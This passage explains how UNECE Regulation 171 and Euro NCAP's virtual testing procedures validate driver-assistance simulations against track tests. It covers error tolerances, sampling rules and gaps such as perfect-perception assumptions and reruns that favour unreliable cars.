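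- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits the system under test within that system's limits.

The annex sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the metrics and the threshold, and should justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. This makes sense for a regulation that covers many kinds of system, since an error of 20 centimetres matters more in a narrow lane than in an empty car park. But two manufacturers could meet the same rule with very different standards of accuracy.

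Manufacturers should also estimate how uncertainty in the inputs, the model's parameters and its basic assumptions affects the results, then add suitable safety margins. UNECE suggests addressing uncertainty in the assumptions by comparing different modelling approaches where possible. One way is to use a second simulator, although two simulators can share the same mistake. The assessor may test the simulation tools, and may ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated if the results do not match well enough.

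Approval under Regulation 171 involves an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on a track and public roads, and monitoring of the system after cars go on sale, so simulation does not replace driving. On public roads, the authority chooses the route and does not have to create dangerous situations. If a relevant type of scenario does not occur during the drive, the manufacturer has to provide evidence from its own validation, which can include virtual tests. Simulation may therefore matter most where the authority has no road result to compare it with.

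The rules are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party adopted a draft of the regulation's 02 series of amendments in early 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Norway's representative worried that the draft's provisions on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A separate May 2026 proposal would revise Annex 5's paragraphs on simulation data and on how critical a simulation tool is, and add a paragraph on tests whose outcomes are not repeatable (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

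### Euro NCAP's numerical limits

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has set numerical limits. A car can legally be sold without a Euro NCAP rating. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, sets out the procedure for using simulation.

The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests. It then predicts the car's performance across a grid of conditions, such as different speeds and impact positions, and gives each cell of the grid a colour from green (best) to red (worst). Euro NCAP randomly selects some cells, tests the car on a track and compares the measurements with the simulation. These are the largest errors it accepts:

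| Type of test | Start of automatic braking | Collision warning | Impact speed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or person ahead | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | Remaining distance ±1.0 m |
| Turning at a junction | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | None |
| Crossing traffic or people | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1.0 m/s | None |
| Emergency lane keeping | Not used | Not used | Not used | Distance to lane edge ±0.2 m |

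The times are differences in time to collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. In all tests except lane-keeping ones, the simulated and measured braking curves must also score at least 0.5 on an ISO similarity scale. In the harder "extended range" of each grid, only this score counts. Euro NCAP marks all these values as provisional until it has more data.

Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for a group if fewer than 75% of the track tests in that group meet the criteria. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which was updated in July, sets the number of tests. If a manufacturer used simulation for every turning scenario, the group would have 30 track tests, and up to seven could fail to meet the criteria.

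A simulation can also meet the limits and still give the wrong verdict. In the turning tests, the car passes only if it avoids the collision. If it stops in time in simulation but hits the target at 3 km/h on the track, the error of 0.8 m/s is within the 1.0 m/s limit. The predicted colour is still wrong, because the tolerance for deciding it is only 2 km/h. Euro NCAP would notice if it tested that cell, since it also compares predicted and measured colours.

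Euro NCAP never selects red cells, where the manufacturer predicts a failure, for these track tests. The tests can therefore reveal overly optimistic predictions but not wrongly predicted failures. This suits a safety rating, because a manufacturer that wrongly predicts a failure only loses points. However, researchers could not use such tests alone to compare simulated and real verdicts in full, because they would have no track results for the predicted failures.

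If a track test without any of the added variations described below does not match the prediction, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and both must match. This allows for an unlucky run, but it also helps unreliable cars. A car that performs as predicted in only half of its runs would pass the check 62.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5²) if the runs are independent.

The biggest limitation for testing DNNs is that manufacturers may assume "perfect perception" in the simulation, meaning that every object within the sensors' ideal field of view is detected. The simulated results can show whether the car brakes early and hard enough once it has detected a pedestrian, but not whether its network would detect the pedestrian. The track tests use the car's real sensors, so they can reveal detection failures, but only with standard dummies and in a limited range of conditions.

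Euro NCAP applies the same division when it awards points for coping with variations. A manufacturer can use virtual tests to predict how the car handles small changes in the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction. For changes that affect perception, the manufacturer has to provide field data. Euro NCAP may check some of these changes on the track, including darkness and cluttered surroundings, but it does not test rain, fog, low sun or unusual-looking vehicles.
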